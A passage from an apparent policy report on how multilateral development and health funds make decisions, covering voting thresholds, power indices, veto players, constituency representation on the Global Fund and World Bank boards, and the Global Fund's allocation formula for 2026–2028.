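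Disputes about who should pay have been much harder to resolve. In Dushanbe in June and July 2026, members from developed countries wanted the next replenishment to draw on a wider range of contributors and new kinds of finance, such as guarantees. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* that developing countries' members feared this would dilute rich countries' obligations under the climate treaties. The German member told the poorest countries that refusing new sources would make them poorer, and Pakistan's member accused Germany of trying to divide and rule.

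Nobody called a vote. A small group from both sides removed the disputed annex, and the board adopted a procedural decision to begin the replenishment and settle the policies on contributions by its first meeting of 2027. The process started on time, but several donors said openly that the text was too weak to help them secure money at home. According to GCF Watch's *DAILY UPDATES* (2026), the United Kingdom had just halved its current pledge to £0.8 billion, which reduced total pledges for the period to $9.6 billion.

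A vote would not have helped either side, because each had far more than the four members needed to block the other's preferred text. But only the donors could threaten to give less money, as at Gavi.

### Three equal blocs at IFAD

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas, started in 1977 with an unusual division of votes. Its founding agreement split 1,800 votes equally among developed donors, oil-exporting developing countries, and the other developing countries, which were to receive the money. No bloc had a majority, and the two developing blocs together had two thirds of the votes.

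The arrangement matched the way IFAD raised its first billion dollars. Oil exporters, rich after the price rises of 1973 and 1974, supplied more than 40 per cent of the money, and developed countries supplied a little over half. A third of the votes was fair to the oil exporters and tolerable to the developed donors.

Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and so did the oil exporters' contributions. Developed countries were soon providing most of the new money but still held only a third of the votes. Negotiations over replenishing the fund became long and difficult, and donors wanted votes to depend on contributions. In January 1995 IFAD's governors agreed to abolish the three blocs, and the change took effect in February 1997, together with the fund's fourth replenishment.

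IFAD now divides membership votes equally among all member countries and contribution votes in proportion to what each has paid in. Each replenishment creates more votes of both kinds. The amended agreement guarantees the former recipient bloc a third of all votes as membership votes. Countries in the bloc can gain more votes by contributing, as several of the larger ones do.

Recipients therefore kept their original third of the votes but lost the near-automatic majority they had held with the oil exporters. That third is a much higher minimum share than basic votes provide at the World Bank. The old categories are still used as lists to fill the 18 seats on the Executive Board, with eight for developed countries, four for oil exporters and six for other developing countries.

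IFAD's original design failed because it fixed the blocs' votes while their payments changed. The GCF and the Multilateral Fund also fix each side's voting strength regardless of what it pays, but only one side pays, so no donor bloc can complain that another holds votes it no longer pays for. Donors can still complain that recipients have too many votes, as they did at the GCF in 2014.

### Funders in the majority at CGIAR

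CGIAR is a network of agricultural research centres, many of them in developing countries, whose crop varieties farmers grow across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its System Council sets strategy and approves the research portfolio. Under CGIAR's 2016 framework, the council has up to 20 voting members, with up to 15 seats for funders and five for developing countries. Developing countries that contribute can also share a funder's seat, and some have done so.

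CGIAR's Council normally works by consensus. If it voted with a two-thirds threshold, the five developing-country members would need two funders to join them to block a proposal, while the 15 funders could pass one on their own. CGIAR's critics have noticed that this is far from an even split.

In 2020, when CGIAR was bringing its separate centres under common management, the International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems published an open letter titled *One CGIAR with two tiers of influence?* The panel, co-chaired by Olivia Yambi, a Tanzanian nutritionist, and Olivier De Schutter, a Belgian lawyer, objected that the reform had little support among its supposed beneficiaries in the global South and that too narrow a group was directing it. The panel also wanted a different kind of farming research, so its complaint was partly about what CGIAR studies as well as who directs it.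 The two are connected because whoever holds most of the seats can choose the research questions.

### What stalled and what freed it

The GCF stalled on individual projects and on its own replenishment. The four-fifths vote ended delays over projects that one or two members opposed. The 2018 replenishment dispute ended three months later in a negotiated agreement, and the 2026 dispute ended in a text that postponed the hardest questions. IFAD overcame donors' unwillingness to keep paying under the old rules only by changing how votes were allocated. The GEF settled its dispute over votes at the beginning by adopting the double majority.

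The GCF's experience is the most useful of these for designing a new board, because the same board has worked both with and without an individual veto. Its record suggests that a board split equally between developed and developing countries can drop the veto without alarming developing countries, if it first agrees which of their rights can never be put to a vote. A new board could perhaps set a lower voting threshold than the GCF's. Both recorded votes would also have passed under the two-thirds rule that the GCF's co-chairs first proposed, unless an unusual number of members who agreed with the two opponents in 2019 were absent.

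None of these rules makes donors contribute. The GCF's developing members can block a replenishment text they dislike, and IFAD's recipients once had a third of the votes and natural allies with another third. In both cases, the countries supplying most of the money could hold back until the terms were acceptable to them, or give less. A double majority protects recipients against bad decisions about money the fund already has, but protects them much less when the fund has to ask for more.

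## Calculating how easily each voting rule passes or blocks a decision

The Global Fund, Gavi and the Green Climate Fund (GCF) all protect minorities on their boards by making motions harder to pass. The American sociologist James Coleman devised a way to measure how much harder in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He counted how many of the possible combinations of members' votes would lead to a decision. By this method, the UN Security Council's original rules had left it "nearly immobilized", and its later enlargement made it even less able to act.

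### Three measures on a board of three

If each of n members votes yes or no, there are 2^n possible vote patterns. Coleman's power to act is the share of these patterns in which the motion passes. A board of three has eight patterns. Under a simple majority rule, the motion passes in four of them, so the board's power to act is 50 per cent. Under unanimity, it passes in only one, or 12.5 per cent. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, gives a fire alarm, which any one person can set off, as an example of the opposite extreme. On a board of three, a motion under that rule would pass in seven of the eight patterns.

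A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing vote combinations in which the motion would fail if that member switched to no. On a three-member board using simple majority, a motion passes with the votes of A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three. A's switch would defeat it in the first two cases, so A's power to prevent action is one half. Under unanimity, it is 1 because every member has a veto.

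Coleman also defined a power to initiate action, the share of failing patterns that a member could turn into passing ones by switching to yes. Under unanimity, this share is one seventh for A, because switching to yes passes a motion only when B and C already support it. A veto therefore gives its holder much more power to block decisions than to pass them.

The Banzhaf index measures each member's share of voting power. It is the number of voting patterns in which that member's vote decides the outcome, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) gives the example of a committee whose members hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes. Kurz uses a simple majority, and the table adds two higher thresholds.

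| Threshold | Power to act | Power to prevent: each large member | Power to prevent: small member | Banzhaf index: each large member | Banzhaf index: small member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |

With a simple majority, any two members can pass a motion, so the member with 2 per cent of the vote has as much power as the others. With a 60 per cent threshold, a motion passes only if both large members support it, and the small member's vote makes no difference. With a 99 per cent threshold, every member has a veto.

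### Twenty members in two groups

This calculation assumes a board of 20 in two groups of ten, like the Global Fund's, with everyone present. It also assumes that each member is as likely to vote yes as no, regardless of how the others vote, which makes all 2^20, or 1,048,576, voting patterns equally likely.

A simple majority of the whole board needs 11 votes. In 184,756 patterns the vote is tied at ten each, and the motion fails. Half of the rest pass:

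(1,048,576 − 184,756) ÷ 2 = 431,910, which is 41.2 per cent of all patterns.

For two thirds in each group, at least seven of each ten must vote yes. Within one group there are 120 ways to get exactly seven yes votes, 45 ways to get eight, 10 to get nine and one to get ten:

120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of the group's 1,024 patterns, or 17.2 per cent.

Both groups must reach seven, so 176 × 176 = 30,976 patterns pass, which is 3.0 per cent.

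The table shows the results for five rules, and also the results when each member has a 70 or 90 per cent chance of supporting a motion.

| Rule | 50% chance of yes | 70% chance of yes | 90% chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of the whole | 41.2% | 95% | over 99% |
| Simple majority in each group | 14.2% | 72% | over 99% |
| Two thirds of the whole | 5.8% | 61% | over 99% |
| Two thirds of the whole and a majority in each group | 5.2% | 58% | over 99% |
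| Two thirds in each group | 3.0% | 42% | 97% |

A strict rule blocks more of the motions that a majority supports as agreement among members falls. If each of the 20 members has a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, the strictest of these rules blocks about one such motion in 40. At 70 per cent it blocks more than half of them, and at 50 per cent it blocks 93 per cent.

Requiring a majority in each group as well as two thirds of the whole board makes little difference. Of the 60,460 voting patterns with at least 14 yes votes, only 5,964 lack a majority in one of the groups. The Global Fund adopted this combined rule as its first fallback threshold for choosing an executive director. If each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, moving to it from two thirds in each group raises the pass rate from 3.0 to 5.2 per cent. The last fallback, a simple majority of the whole board, raises the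 pass rate by far the most.

All five rules treat the 20 members alike, so each member's Banzhaf index is always 5 per cent, but Coleman's measures vary with the rule. When the rule changes from a simple majority of the whole to two thirds in each group, each member's power to prevent action rises from 21 to 48 per cent, while the power to initiate it falls from 15 to 1.5 per cent. A strict rule therefore gives an implementing country more protection but a smaller chance of getting its own proposals through.

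### The same sums for real boards

The next table applies the method to boards whose rules appear in earlier sections, again assuming full attendance and no abstentions. For the GCF before 2019, not objecting counts as a "yes".

| Board and rule | 50% chance of yes | 70% chance of yes | 90% chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund: 10 of 14, with at least 4 of each 7 | 8.6% | 57% | 99% |
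| Gavi: 18 of 27 | 6.1% | 73% | over 99% |
| Global Fund: 7 of each 10 | 3.0% | 42% | 97% |
| GCF before July 2019: all 24 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 8% |
| GCF as its co-chairs proposed: 8 of each 12 | 3.8% | 52% | 99% |
| GCF as adopted: 20 of 24, with no more than 3 against in either group | 0.07% | 10% | 90% |

The GCF's 2019 rule change made motions with wide support much easier to pass. If each of 24 members has a one in ten chance of objecting, at least one objects to 92 per cent of motions, so the old rule, under which a single objection blocked a motion, would pass only 8 per cent. The new rule would pass 90 per cent. It is still much stricter than the other boards' rules, and it would pass about a fifth as many contested motions as the rule in the co-chairs' draft.

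Gavi's board passes more contested motions than the Global Fund's partly because it has no separate voting groups.

### Why 16 per cent is a veto at the IMF

With weighted votes, the method counts the same patterns but adds up the votes of those in favour. An IMF motion that needs 85 per cent of the votes fails without the United States, because the other 190 members together have 83.51 per cent. A member has a veto whenever its share of the votes is larger than the difference between 100 per cent and the threshold.

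In 1969 the IMF's members raised the threshold for major decisions from 80 to 85 per cent, which let the United States contribute a smaller share and keep its veto, according to *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002). The economist Dennis Leech calculated Coleman's measures and the Banzhaf index for the IMF's Board of Governors in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 per cent of the votes and Japan 6.30 per cent.

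| Threshold | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | US Banzhaf index | Japan's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 70% | 3.2% | over 99.9% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

On ordinary decisions, the United States had about 18 per cent of the votes but 25 per cent of the power. Its vote decided the outcome whenever the other members' yes votes came to between roughly 32 and 50 per cent of the total. If many small members vote at random, their yes and no votes roughly balance, so the yes votes usually fall in that range. Every other member had a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes.

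With an 85 per cent threshold, the United States and Japan had almost the same Banzhaf index because nearly every voting pattern that passed needed both countries' votes. Only about one pattern in 80,000 passed, so there was hardly any power to divide among the members. The index measures each member's share of that power, so Japan's similar score does not mean that it had gained useful influence.

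The same caution applies to low-income countries' figures. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, repeats the exercise with recent votes. Ethiopia has 0.09 per cent of the votes. Its share of power is 0.08 per cent at a 50 per cent threshold and almost doubles to 0.15 per cent at 85 per cent, but the total power being shared is much smaller at the higher threshold.

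The gap between votes and power has not closed. By Petróczy's figures, the United States now has 16.49 per cent of the votes but 23.3 per cent of the power on ordinary decisions. Leech would remove the gap by changing the weights. For the United States to have 17.55 per cent of the power in 1999, its share of the votes would have had to fall to about 14 per cent for ordinary decisions, or rise to about 70 per cent for decisions that need an 85 per cent majority. Petróczy would keep the weights and raise the threshold for ordinary decisions to 58 or 59 per cent. That would bring every member's power close to its votes, but would cut the power to act from about one half to roughly a quarter. Ethiopia would gain about a hundredth of a percentage point of power, which hardly seems worth that loss.

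Petróczy reports that a 2006 study by Leech and a co-author considered restoring basic votes to their original 1946 weight. Poorer countries would have been better represented, but the United States' voting power would still have exceeded its share of the votes.

Leech concludes that the 85 per cent rule works against the United States, which would have more influence if simple majorities decided everything. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the talks that created the IMF, made a similar argument in 1943, warning that a high threshold would limit American power to change things as much as it increased American power to stop them. The Americans wanted a high threshold and got it. The argument holds for a country that wants change, but a country that is mostly content with the IMF as it is has good reason to prefer a certain veto to a better chance of passing its own proposals.

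### Members who do not flip coins

Real board members do not vote at random or independently of each other. Donors share interests, neighbouring countries consult each other, and all members read the same board papers. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) acknowledges that real votes often clearly violate the assumption of independence.

How often a rule passes a motion depends heavily on whether members' leanings are assumed to be independent or shared. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) cites Philip Straffin's result that the Banzhaf index suits members whose leanings are independent, while the rival Shapley–Shubik index suits members who share a common leaning. If all 20 members have the same chance of voting yes on a given motion, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, a rule requiring two thirds of each group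 passes 28 per cent of motions instead of 3 per cent, and a simple majority of the whole board passes 48 per cent.

If the members of each group always vote together, the threshold makes no difference. The board in the 20-member example then has two voters with ten votes each, and all five rules need support from both, so a decision passes in a quarter of the voting patterns under every rule. Lower thresholds make decisions easier to pass only when at least one group is divided, and division within a group was not the problem at the GCF's failed meeting of July 2018.

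Groups may also lean in opposite directions without being fully united. If each donor has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a motion and each implementer has a 30 per cent chance, a simple majority of the whole board passes it 81 per cent of the time. A rule requiring two thirds of each group passes it 1 per cent of the time. The second rule almost always blocks the motion, even though most board members usually support it, because most implementers oppose it. The board has two groups in order to protect implementers in such cases.

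Another difficulty is that boards rarely vote on random proposals. Staff and committees consult members first, rewrite proposals that would fail and withhold those they cannot fix. If each member of the Global Fund's board had a 90 per cent chance of supporting each motion, the board would have had only a 31 per cent chance of passing all 45 of its recent decisions, so members had evidently dealt with most of their disagreements beforehand.

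The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that nothing can be learned about European Union decisions from power indices, because the indices leave out what members want. Leech replied that the indices are a tool for designing institutions and are not meant to model behaviour. Coleman took much the same view as Leech, and thought that analysing the rules could usefully inform predictions but not serve as their basis.

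That defence is fair, but it limits how the percentages can be used. The 3 per cent figure for the Global Fund, for example, is not a forecast of the share of motions its board will pass. Comparisons between rules are more reliable. Any motion that wins two thirds of each group also wins a majority of the whole board, so a rule requiring the former can never pass more motions than a rule requiring the latter, however members' votes are related. But a rule requiring a simple majority in each group and one requiring two thirds of the whole board can each pass motions that the other would block, so the better choice depends on whether the board expects to divide between its groups or within them.

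These calculations also matter for boards that decide by consensus, as Leech argues of the IMF, because members bargain with each other's voting strength in mind. If four objectors can block a decision, the other members have to offer them something to get it passed. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, likewise allow that the vote members expect may shape the consensus they reach.

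### More vetoes, fewer changes

Unlike power indices, Tsebelis's veto player theory accounts for what members want. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the existing policy. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to that policy.

Suppose a board sends 40 per cent of its money to low-income countries. Donors would like 50 per cent and implementers 70, and each group prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. Donors will accept anything between 40 and 60 per cent, because 60 is as far from their ideal as 40 is. Implementers will accept anything between 40 and 100. The two groups can therefore agree on any figure between 40 and 60. The table shows what happens when a third group gets a veto.

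| Third group's ideal | What it accepts | What all three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 to 80% | 40 to 60%, as before |
| 45% | 40 to 50% | 40 to 50% |
| 30% | 20 to 40% | No change |

Adding a player with a veto never widens the range of possible changes and often narrows it, by an amount that depends on how far apart the players' positions are. If the new player's ideal lies between those of the two existing players, the range stays the same, and Tsebelis calls the new player "absorbed". A separate veto for civil society would therefore do little to slow a board if civil society's views always fell between those of donors and implementers, but on the Global Fund's board they sometimes fall outside that range.

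Two boards with identical votes and vetoes can also send quite different amounts to the poorest countries, depending on who has the right to make the proposal. In the original example, donors who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose 50 per cent, their ideal, while implementers with that right will propose just under 60 per cent. The proposer's advantage shrinks as the number of vetoes grows, because there are fewer acceptable proposals to choose from.

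A voting group that decides by a two-thirds majority is a veto player made up of several people. Raising the threshold inside it works much like adding vetoes, since more of its members must favor the change. Tsebelis uses the European Union as an example of lowering the threshold. Its governments in practice decided by unanimity until 1987, when the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. Governments changed the rule because they wanted the single market, so the new rule was probably not the only cause.

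Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls the resulting resistance to change "policy stability" and does not judge it good or bad, because that depends on what it preserves. At the World Bank, stability keeps the poorest countries' share of the votes small, while at the GCF it protects developing countries' access to finance.

How easily a decision passes also depends on what happens if the board approves no proposal. Tsebelis notes that, strictly speaking, members compare a proposal with this default outcome, which is usually the existing policy but need not be. For instance, a board may not yet have a rule for sharing out a new medicine. If it cannot agree on one, the doses may wait in a warehouse or go to whoever can pay. The countries that fare worst under that default lose the most from every veto, including their own.

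## How one board member speaks for twenty countries

Twenty or more governments may have to agree on a position before the board member who represents them can vote. All ten implementer seats on the Global Fund's board represent several countries or organisations, while five of the donor seats represent one country each, according to the Global Fund's *2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment Draft Report*, an independent review by the firm Morrow Sodali.

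### From committee papers to a vote

A board cycle at the Global Fund begins six to eight weeks before the board meets, when its three standing committees discuss upcoming issues, according to the civil society network GFAN (2025). Each constituency has a seat on the strategy committee or the finance committee, but there are too few seats for every constituency to sit on both. A constituency without a seat on one of them can observe that committee or send a statement for its leaders to read out. It therefore has little influence on some subjects until others have shaped the proposal.

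The committees' recommendations should reach the board five weeks before the meeting. The board also gets 20 to 30 documents and presentations. In each constituency, a focal point passes the papers to the member countries, collects their comments and arranges calls. The Global Fund publishes guidelines for this work, but constituencies write their own rules, which run from one page to more than 60. Some constituencies also have working groups that follow the board's committees and prepare talking points.

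The delegation then writes a short statement of its positions and circulates it in the days before the meeting. Delegations compare statements, meet each other and sometimes agree to amend a motion. At the meeting, the board member usually reads the statement aloud and, if the board votes, casts the constituency's single vote.

Reading from an agreed text protects the countries that are not in the room, but it leaves the member little freedom to negotiate. If another delegation offers a compromise during the meeting, the member must either accept it without consulting the 20 governments or reject one that most of them might have liked. Crowded agendas make negotiating even harder. The assessors found that there was usually time for only one round of comments and a reply from staff, and that members could end up voting before all their questions were answered. The Global Fund's *Governance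 Effectiveness* (2026), a paper for the July board meeting, suggests keeping statements in writing and using the meeting for debate. It acknowledges that constituencies might then have to prepare differently, since their members would need the freedom to respond during the meeting.

### Short deadlines, languages and rotation

Many implementer members do their board work on top of a full-time job. For donor members, it is more often part of the job, and some have teams that read and summarise the papers for them. Focal points tend to help mainly the board member who appointed them, which leaves the other countries in the constituency with less support. One person told the assessors that contact within the constituency happened only before board meetings and was often rushed.

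In the assessors' survey, about nine in ten board members agreed that their constituency contributed effectively at meetings. But constituency representatives gave open communication within their own constituency one of their ten lowest scores. Board members were largely judging their own work, so the representatives' answers are probably the better guide to how well consultation works.

Distance and language add to the cost. The Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the adequacy of the resources available to implementer constituencies* (2015) estimated that visiting every capital in a constituency and holding one regional meeting would cost a board member from about $22,000 in South-East Asia to $61,000 in western and central Africa. Western and central Africa also had the fewest broadband connections, 0.3 for every 100 people, so its constituency had the greatest need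 to meet in person.

The board works mainly in English, and constituencies told the inspectors that the lack of translated papers was a crucial gap. The Global Fund has since provided translations of board and committee documents. Nearly a decade later, the assessors still found that some constituencies had too little time to translate everything before a meeting and that the preparatory meetings lacked translation.

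Constituencies also differ in how they choose a board member. Some rotate the seat among countries, some leave it with one country, and others invite applications. Rotation gives each country a turn, but each new member has to learn the Global Fund's policies from the beginning. It helps if the old and new members overlap and if former members mentor their successors. Several people told the assessors that the board needed more senior members, such as serving health ministers. A minister can commit a government more easily than an official can, but has less time to read the papers and may lose office in a reshuffle.

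### When the countries disagree

Suppose 12 of the 22 countries that share a Global Fund seat support a motion and 10 oppose it. Their board member has one vote and cannot divide it. If the member votes yes, the count does not show the 10 objections. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote at the Global Fund, so abstaining to reflect the split would favor the 10 countries that oppose the motion.

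At the IMF and the World Bank, a director casts a constituency's votes as a block, so a dissenting country's votes count for the side it opposes. Suppose a constituency has 20 equal members that together hold 2 per cent of the votes. If 11 are in favour and nine against, the director casts the full 2 per cent in favour, as if all 20 had agreed. The Global Environment Facility allows separate votes, which would put 1.1 per cent in favour and 0.9 per cent against, a net 0.2 percentage points in favour.

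A country that keeps losing these arguments can try to join another constituency, because the World Bank's members form their groups voluntarily. It takes its votes with it, so the threat to leave works best for a large member. A typical low-income country has so few votes that few directors would notice losing them. It depends on its director being willing to report its objection to the board, even when the director votes the other way.

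### The African Constituency Bureau

The African Constituency Bureau in Addis Ababa supports the two Global Fund board seats that, by its count, represent 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. African health ministers resolved in 2012 to create it, and it opened in 2017. Its staff analyse board papers, write briefing notes and talking points, train new representatives and help the countries agree on common positions.

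In July 2026, for example, the board considered whether to let countries use the Global Fund's purchasing platform to buy medicines with other money, including their own. African countries have different interests here, since some have well-developed purchasing systems and others need help to pay suppliers on time. According to the African Constituency Bureau, the two African constituencies welcomed the platform as a voluntary option, which would let countries with good systems keep using them and the rest use the Fund's. The board approved the policy.

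Making a service optional is a good way to settle a disagreement because no country has to give anything up. It would not help a constituency whose members disagree about how to divide a fixed sum, since more for one country means less for another.

Two of the African Constituency Bureau's funders, the Gates Foundation and the French programme L'Initiative, evaluated its first five years. The evaluators surveyed country coordinating mechanisms, the national committees that oversee Global Fund grants. According to the Bureau's summary of the results, 94 per cent of them were satisfied or very satisfied with how the Bureau prepared for board meetings. The evaluators also found that African representatives had won support from other constituencies and took an active part in debates on how to share money between diseases.

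The results on influence were weaker. Fifty-three per cent of the committees thought their representation had only "moderately" enabled the African constituencies to get the board decisions they wanted. The evaluation could not show how much of either result was due to the Bureau, because it had no similar organisation for comparison and the Bureau had no overall framework for measuring its results. The health ministers who had founded the Bureau were also hardly involved in its work.

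African governments had given the Bureau no money by the time of the evaluation. Its funders in 2022 were the Global Fund itself, the Gates Foundation and British, French and German public agencies, according to the African Constituency Bureau's *Making Global Health Funds Work for Africa* (2022). In February 2026 it received another $763,000 for 11 months, according to the Gates Foundation's *African Constituency Bureau* (2026). Donors therefore pay for much of the advice that African members use when they negotiate with donors. The evaluation shows no sign that funders dictated positions, but they could close the office by not renewing their grants. The Bureau wants African governments to take over its funding within a decade.

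### Paying for consultation

The other implementer constituencies have no such bureau and rely more heavily on the Global Fund. In 2009 the Fund began offering all ten constituencies up to $80,000 a year each for travel, meetings, communication and staff. It raised the limit to $100,000 in 2014, which is about $4,500 per country in a constituency of 22.

The inspectors calculated that the ten constituencies had just over $2 million between them in 2014. About $861,000 came from this scheme, and the Global Fund spent another $474,000 on their travel to board and committee meetings. The constituencies raised the remaining $682,000 elsewhere, and some worried that this outside money would not last. Between 2012 and 2014, they spent three quarters of their funding from the scheme on travel and consultation and only 4 per cent on communication and training.

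The inspectors recommended replacing equal shares with funding based on need. The Global Fund's *Constituency Funding Policy* (2016) partly did this, keeping a base of up to $100,000 and adding money for constituencies with special difficulties, such as long distances or many languages. The total may not exceed an average of $1.5 million a year without the board's approval. Constituencies can use the money to pay a focal point or hire outside experts, but not to pay the board member or the alternate, so a member with another full-time job gets help with the work but isn't paid to spend more time on it.

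### The 2026 dispute over delegations

In the first half of 2026, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Global Fund's board and its committees agreed to limit the size of delegations at board meetings, then adjusted the limit after constituencies responded, according to the *Report of the Coordinating Group & the Board Leadership* (2026). The July paper on governance proposed sending fewer people in person and letting others join online.

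There are reasonable arguments for limiting the number of people each delegation can bring. The Developing Country NGO Delegation reports that the Global Fund had to close a $130 million gap in its operating budget. Constituencies also have less money for travel, so a limit could narrow the difference between delegations that can afford to bring many people and those that cannot.

Limiting every delegation to the same size affects large constituencies more than donors with their own seats. The rules in force in 2015 normally allowed ten people per delegation. Such a donor could bring ten of its officials, but in a constituency of 24 countries, at least 14 had nobody in the room. With five places, at least 19 would have nobody there. Online access would help them follow the debate, but much of the bargaining takes place in meetings between delegations.

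The board's ethics committee was divided on the idea in May, and many constituencies urged caution in July. The board was not asked for a decision, and the committee planned to keep discussing the idea in October and into 2027. A limit that rose with the number of countries in a constituency would save less money but would address the main objection. Cutting the constituency funding scheme instead would save very little, since three years at the 2016 ceiling would cost $4.5 million.

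### The World Bank's voice package

The World Bank's large constituencies have similar problems, which the support measures from the 2025 Shareholding Review were meant to ease. The most practical measure is an extra research analyst for directors who represent 20 or more countries. The Bank had already piloted this, and the Development Committee reports a very positive evaluation. The secondment programme brings officials from client countries to Washington for six months. Its five extra places should give a few more governments someone who knows how the Bank works, but these officials return home and do not add to a director's permanent staff.

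The working group on low-income countries gives the executive board a regular forum for those countries' views on the Bank's wider policies. The board had no such forum before, although donors and borrowers already discuss low-income countries when they negotiate IDA's funding. Senior managers will also hold regular informal meetings with the directors who represent low-income countries and name contacts for them. Clients are to speak earlier in Development Committee discussions.

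The directors did not agree to let the largest constituencies appoint a second alternate director, as the IMF does. An alternate can take the director's place at a meeting, which an analyst cannot do, so a second one would help when meetings clash. The change would not have taken any votes from other members, but like the rise in basic votes, it required a treaty amendment and fell short of the 85 per cent needed. The directors also considered electing every member of the board, which would have ended some countries' right to appoint their own director, but that failed for the same reason.

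### Whether staff can make up for votes

Extra staff are most useful to members who already have enough votes to affect the result. The Global Fund's two African members need two more implementers to block a motion, and staff can help win their support by preparing a well-argued position early. At the World Bank, a good analyst may help the low-income countries' directors improve a policy or persuade a colleague, but cannot make up for those countries' tiny share of the votes.

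Votes are also less useful without staff. Implementers have half the votes at the Global Fund, yet several people told the assessors that donors were better prepared and spoke up more. In the survey, however, both groups generally said they took part effectively in decisions.

An analyst cannot remove all the causes of this silence. Many donor governments on the board also give aid directly to the countries that implementers represent. Implementers told the assessors that they had to be careful what they said to avoid endangering that aid. A secret ballot would protect them only when they vote.

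Support is also easier to withdraw than a vote. Taking a seat from implementers would require changing the Global Fund's bylaws, which four implementer members could block. But their travel money depends on the annual operating budget, and the African Constituency Bureau's latest Gates grant lasts less than a year. At the World Bank, the five additional secondments will start only once the Bank finds the money for them.

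## Formulas, expert panels and approval without a vote

A board member who must consult 20 governments can do so on a rule that changes every three years, but hardly on every grant made under it. The Global Fund and IDA, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, therefore use formulas to calculate most countries' shares. The Global Fund and Gavi also ask outside experts to judge countries' applications.

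### From pledges to country allocations

The Global Fund first had to calculate how much it could distribute in grants for 2026–2028. Its board paper, *2026–2028 Allocation Period* (2026), starts with donors' pledges and arrives at a much smaller sum.

| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Pledges | 12.643 |
| Exchange-rate, risk and other adjustments | −0.588 |
| Money left over from 2023–2025 | +0.200 |
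| Running costs for 2027–2029 | −0.930 |
| Contributions restricted to particular uses | −0.544 |
| Catalytic Investments | −0.260 |
| Money that countries will probably leave unspent | +0.263 |
| Total for country allocations (after rounding) | 10.783 |

The board approved these sums in February 2026. The total was 17.9 per cent below the original allocations for the previous three years, according to the Global Fund's presentation of the results, *Grant Cycle 8* (2026).

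Staff then divide the total between the three diseases. The board approved the split in November 2024, a year before donors made most of their pledges. If the total is $12 billion or less, HIV gets 49.6 per cent, tuberculosis 18.6 per cent and malaria 31.8 per cent. Above that, the shares change linearly, reaching 40, 25 and 35 per cent at $17 billion. A total of $14.5 billion, for example, would have given HIV 44.8 per cent.

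For each disease, the Global Fund uses a formula to calculate each country's initial allocation. Its *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. Staff calculate the country's share of the disease burden in all eligible countries. For HIV, the burden is the number of people living with the virus. For tuberculosis, it is the number of new cases plus ten times the number of multidrug-resistant ones. For malaria, it depends mostly on cases and deaths.
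2. They multiply this share by a number for economic capacity, which is 1 for the poorest countries and falls towards 0 as national income per person rises.
3. They rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent and apply them to the money for that disease.

Suppose three countries have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the burden and $900 million to share. The first two are poor enough to score 1 for economic capacity, and the third scores 0.5. Their weighted shares are 50, 30 and 10, which add up to 90, so they get $500 million, $300 million and $100 million. Without the income weight, the third country would get $180 million.

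An allocation for one disease is then normally set at no less than $500,000, and no country may get more than 10 per cent of the money for a disease or 7.5 per cent of the total. Other donors' expected spending can change a country's amount by up to a quarter. A further step moves some money from countries with large increases to those facing the steepest cuts. In the previous cycle, this kept the largest cuts to 19 per cent for HIV, 25 per cent for malaria and 30 per cent for tuberculosis.

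Finally, a staff panel uses its judgement to adjust the figures for factors such as conflict, gaps in treatment and how well a country has spent earlier grants. The board had allowed staff to move a little money between diseases at this stage to protect malaria programmes in poorer countries. The disease split alone would have given malaria about $3.43 billion, but it received $3.54 billion. Roughly $70 million of the difference came from HIV and $40 million from tuberculosis.

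That left HIV with $5.28 billion. In 2024, staff had estimated that keeping essential HIV services going would cost at least $5.4 billion, according to the Global Fund's *Allocation Methodology for Grant Cycle 8* (2024). Almost every country's allocation fell. Low-income countries' share of the total rose from 40.2 to 42.6 per cent, but on those figures their combined allocation still fell from about $5.3 billion to $4.6 billion.

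### Which steps the board votes on

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Overall method and disease split | Board |
| Measures of burden, income weights, minimum and maximum shares | Strategy Committee |
| Total for country allocations | Board |
| Limit on moving money between diseases | Board |
| Factors that staff may consider in the final adjustments | Strategy Committee |
| Each country's final adjustment | Panel of staff |
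| Approval of grants | Board, on the staff's recommendation |

Some decisions the board leaves to others move a lot of money. In October 2024 the Strategy Committee changed the income weights to favour poorer countries. At a total allocation of $13.1 billion, this change alone would have moved $185 million to low-income countries. The full board only acknowledged the decision a month later. Its members had broadly supported the idea at a retreat that July, but a constituency whose committee seat was on the finance committee had no vote on how strongly the new weights should favour poorer countries.

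The Strategy Committee also sees every adjustment that staff make by judgement. The full board hears only of those that exceed both 15 per cent and $5 million, so staff could take $14 million from a $100 million allocation without telling it.

### Review by outside experts

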